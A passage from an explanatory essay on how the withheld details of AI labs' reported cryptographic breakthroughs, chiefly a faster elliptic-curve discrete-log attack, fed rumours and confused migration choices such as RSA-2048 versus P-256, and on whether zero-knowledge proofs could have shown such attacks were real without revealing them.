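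Academic research also points towards elliptic curves. According to Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, researchers in Bochum published a new algorithm for ordinary computers in late October. It built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's refutation earlier that month of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that certain basic logic problems take exponential time. For a curve of b bits, the best earlier general methods take about 2^(b/2) steps, or 2^128 for P-256. The new algorithm takes 2^(c·b/(log b)^(1/4)) steps, for some constant c.

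That is faster for large enough curves, but the result does not give the actual number of steps for P-256. With logarithms to base 2, the exponent for P-256 is about 152c. If c were 1, the new method would need about 2^152 steps and be slower than the old one. If c were 1/2, P-256 would need about 2^76 steps, which a rich government might manage, and P-384 would need about 2^112. These values of c are only illustrations, and nobody has publicly recovered a private key this way.

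They do show why the missing details matter for interim measures. If the secret attack behaves like the second example, moving from P-256 to P-384 would protect well for a while. If it works about equally well on both curves, Mozilla's preference for P-384 would achieve little. Mozilla wrote that it didn't believe P-384 to be at immediate risk, but for some parts of Firefox it had not yet decided whether to move to stronger older algorithms or go straight to post-quantum ones. An estimate of the computation the attack needs on each curve would have made that decision easier, even without the method.

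The Bochum algorithm also gives attackers a partly public starting point, so a capable intelligence agency might find the result without help from OpenAI or Anthropic. A criminal group without such expertise would have much more difficulty, so a published method would help the group more than it would help the agency, provided the group could afford to run the attack.

### The cost of leaving people to guess

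The most damaging false rumour of the period was that AI researchers had broken RSA-2048, the size of RSA key that protects much of the internet. Mowshowitz thinks much of the early talk misread Aaronson's remark that the laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". On 28 November the forecaster Peter Wildeford was still calling the whole matter an "if". Elon Musk, who had helped to spread the RSA rumour, said on 4 December that there was "no immediate risk". The same day, OpenAI's Mark Chen denied that anyone had proved that ordinary computers can match quantum ones. Mowshowitz says the former hedge fund manager Martin Shkreli had made that claim to provoke people.

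According to ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*, Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne blamed Anthropic for letting speculation build for weeks. But OpenAI and Anthropic had separate findings about older cryptography, and if they had denied the RSA rumour outright, they would have narrowed the list of ciphers that might be weak.

Before the official warning, Zakura, a team that builds software for the cryptocurrency Zcash, urged users to leave one of its older systems for hiding payments. The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026) reports that Zakura cited the Riemann proof and unsubstantiated rumours about factoring. Analysts at the brokerage K33 pointed out that the Riemann proof does not provide a way to attack cryptography, and Zakura itself called a practical break of the older system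 highly speculative.

A rushed defence can lose more money than the attack it is meant to prevent. In October the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake warned that, in the worst case, someone might break the currency's signatures within months, and he called on the industry to prepare for a "bunker mode". The Block's *'Don't rush anything'* (2026) reports that Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, took the danger seriously but advised against rushing, because he had lost more money in botched transfers to new wallets than to hackers.

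The rumour's effect on prices is harder to establish. Freedom Bunker's headline linked a bitcoin price of $58,000 to panic over broken encryption, but many things move that price, and nobody has isolated its effect.

Organisations with many old systems had the less visible problem of not knowing which to replace first. Suppose a hospital uses RSA-2048 for remote access and P-256 for its website. Mozilla lists both among the weaker algorithms it wants to replace. Google says the new certificates should ideally come from authorities that meet CNSA 1.0, an older US government standard that calls for P-384 or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. A specialist could work out from this that RSA-2048 is a poor alternative to P-256, but a hospital administrator probably couldn't. The administrator might see that Google Trust Services now issues RSA chains by default, assume that RSA is safer, and spend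 the first year's budget on the wrong system.

The timing of the announcements made this worse. The NSA's warning about older systems came two days after Anthropic's papers on the mathematics behind the new ones, and MeriTalk's report presented the warning as following those papers. An administrator who confused the two might have put off the move to post-quantum cryptography, the opposite of what the NSA wanted.

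### Whether a zero-knowledge proof would have helped

Outsiders had no checkable evidence of the weaknesses. Google's team had faced a similar problem in March and, according to Gidney, settled on a zero-knowledge proof as a compromise. Babbush and Neven had urged other teams to do the same. But no one seems to have publicly proposed a zero-knowledge proof for the December weaknesses in the days after the warning, so the reasoning below is the author's own.

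The simplest useful statement would be "some program recovers private keys for cipher C in at most N steps". As with Google's proof, verifiers would need to read the checking program, which would have to contain the rules of cipher C. The proof would hide the method but reveal the cipher and the limit on steps, both of which OpenAI and Anthropic had decided to withhold.

A more elaborate proof could hide the cipher's name by showing only that a program breaks at least one cipher on a public list, such as RSA-2048, P-256 or X25519. Cryptographers have known how to build proofs of this kind since the 1990s. Such a proof would have shown sceptics that the companies weren't bluffing, but the hospital would still not have known whether to start with its website or its remote access.

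The attack might also have been unsuitable for a proof of this kind. Google could run its circuit for a single addition on an ordinary computer, but an attack of 2^90 steps would take far too long to run inside a virtual machine, so the companies would have needed a formal proof of its running time. They might not have had one, because running-time estimates for many of the best attacks, including the number field sieve, rest on unproved assumptions.

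They could instead have solved a smaller problem of the same kind that outsiders had chosen, and published the answer. That would have been convincing and easy to check, but it would have identified the cipher. The size of the problem they could solve would also have suggested how close the attack was to breaking real keys.

Lack of proof does not seem to have held back the main defenders. Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare all acted within days, and the NCSC had vouched for the discovery. They needed specifics more than further evidence that the discovery was real. A list of the weak ciphers, with a rough estimate of the effort needed to break each, would have helped them more than a proof that withheld both, though it would also have told attackers where to concentrate. By 4 December that objection was weaker for P-256, which the press and the browser makers had already singled out. It still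 applied to any other weak cipher that nobody had yet guessed.

A zero-knowledge proof could not have ended the RSA rumour either. A company can prove that it has an attack, but it has no comparable way to prove that it doesn't have one, let alone that nobody else does.
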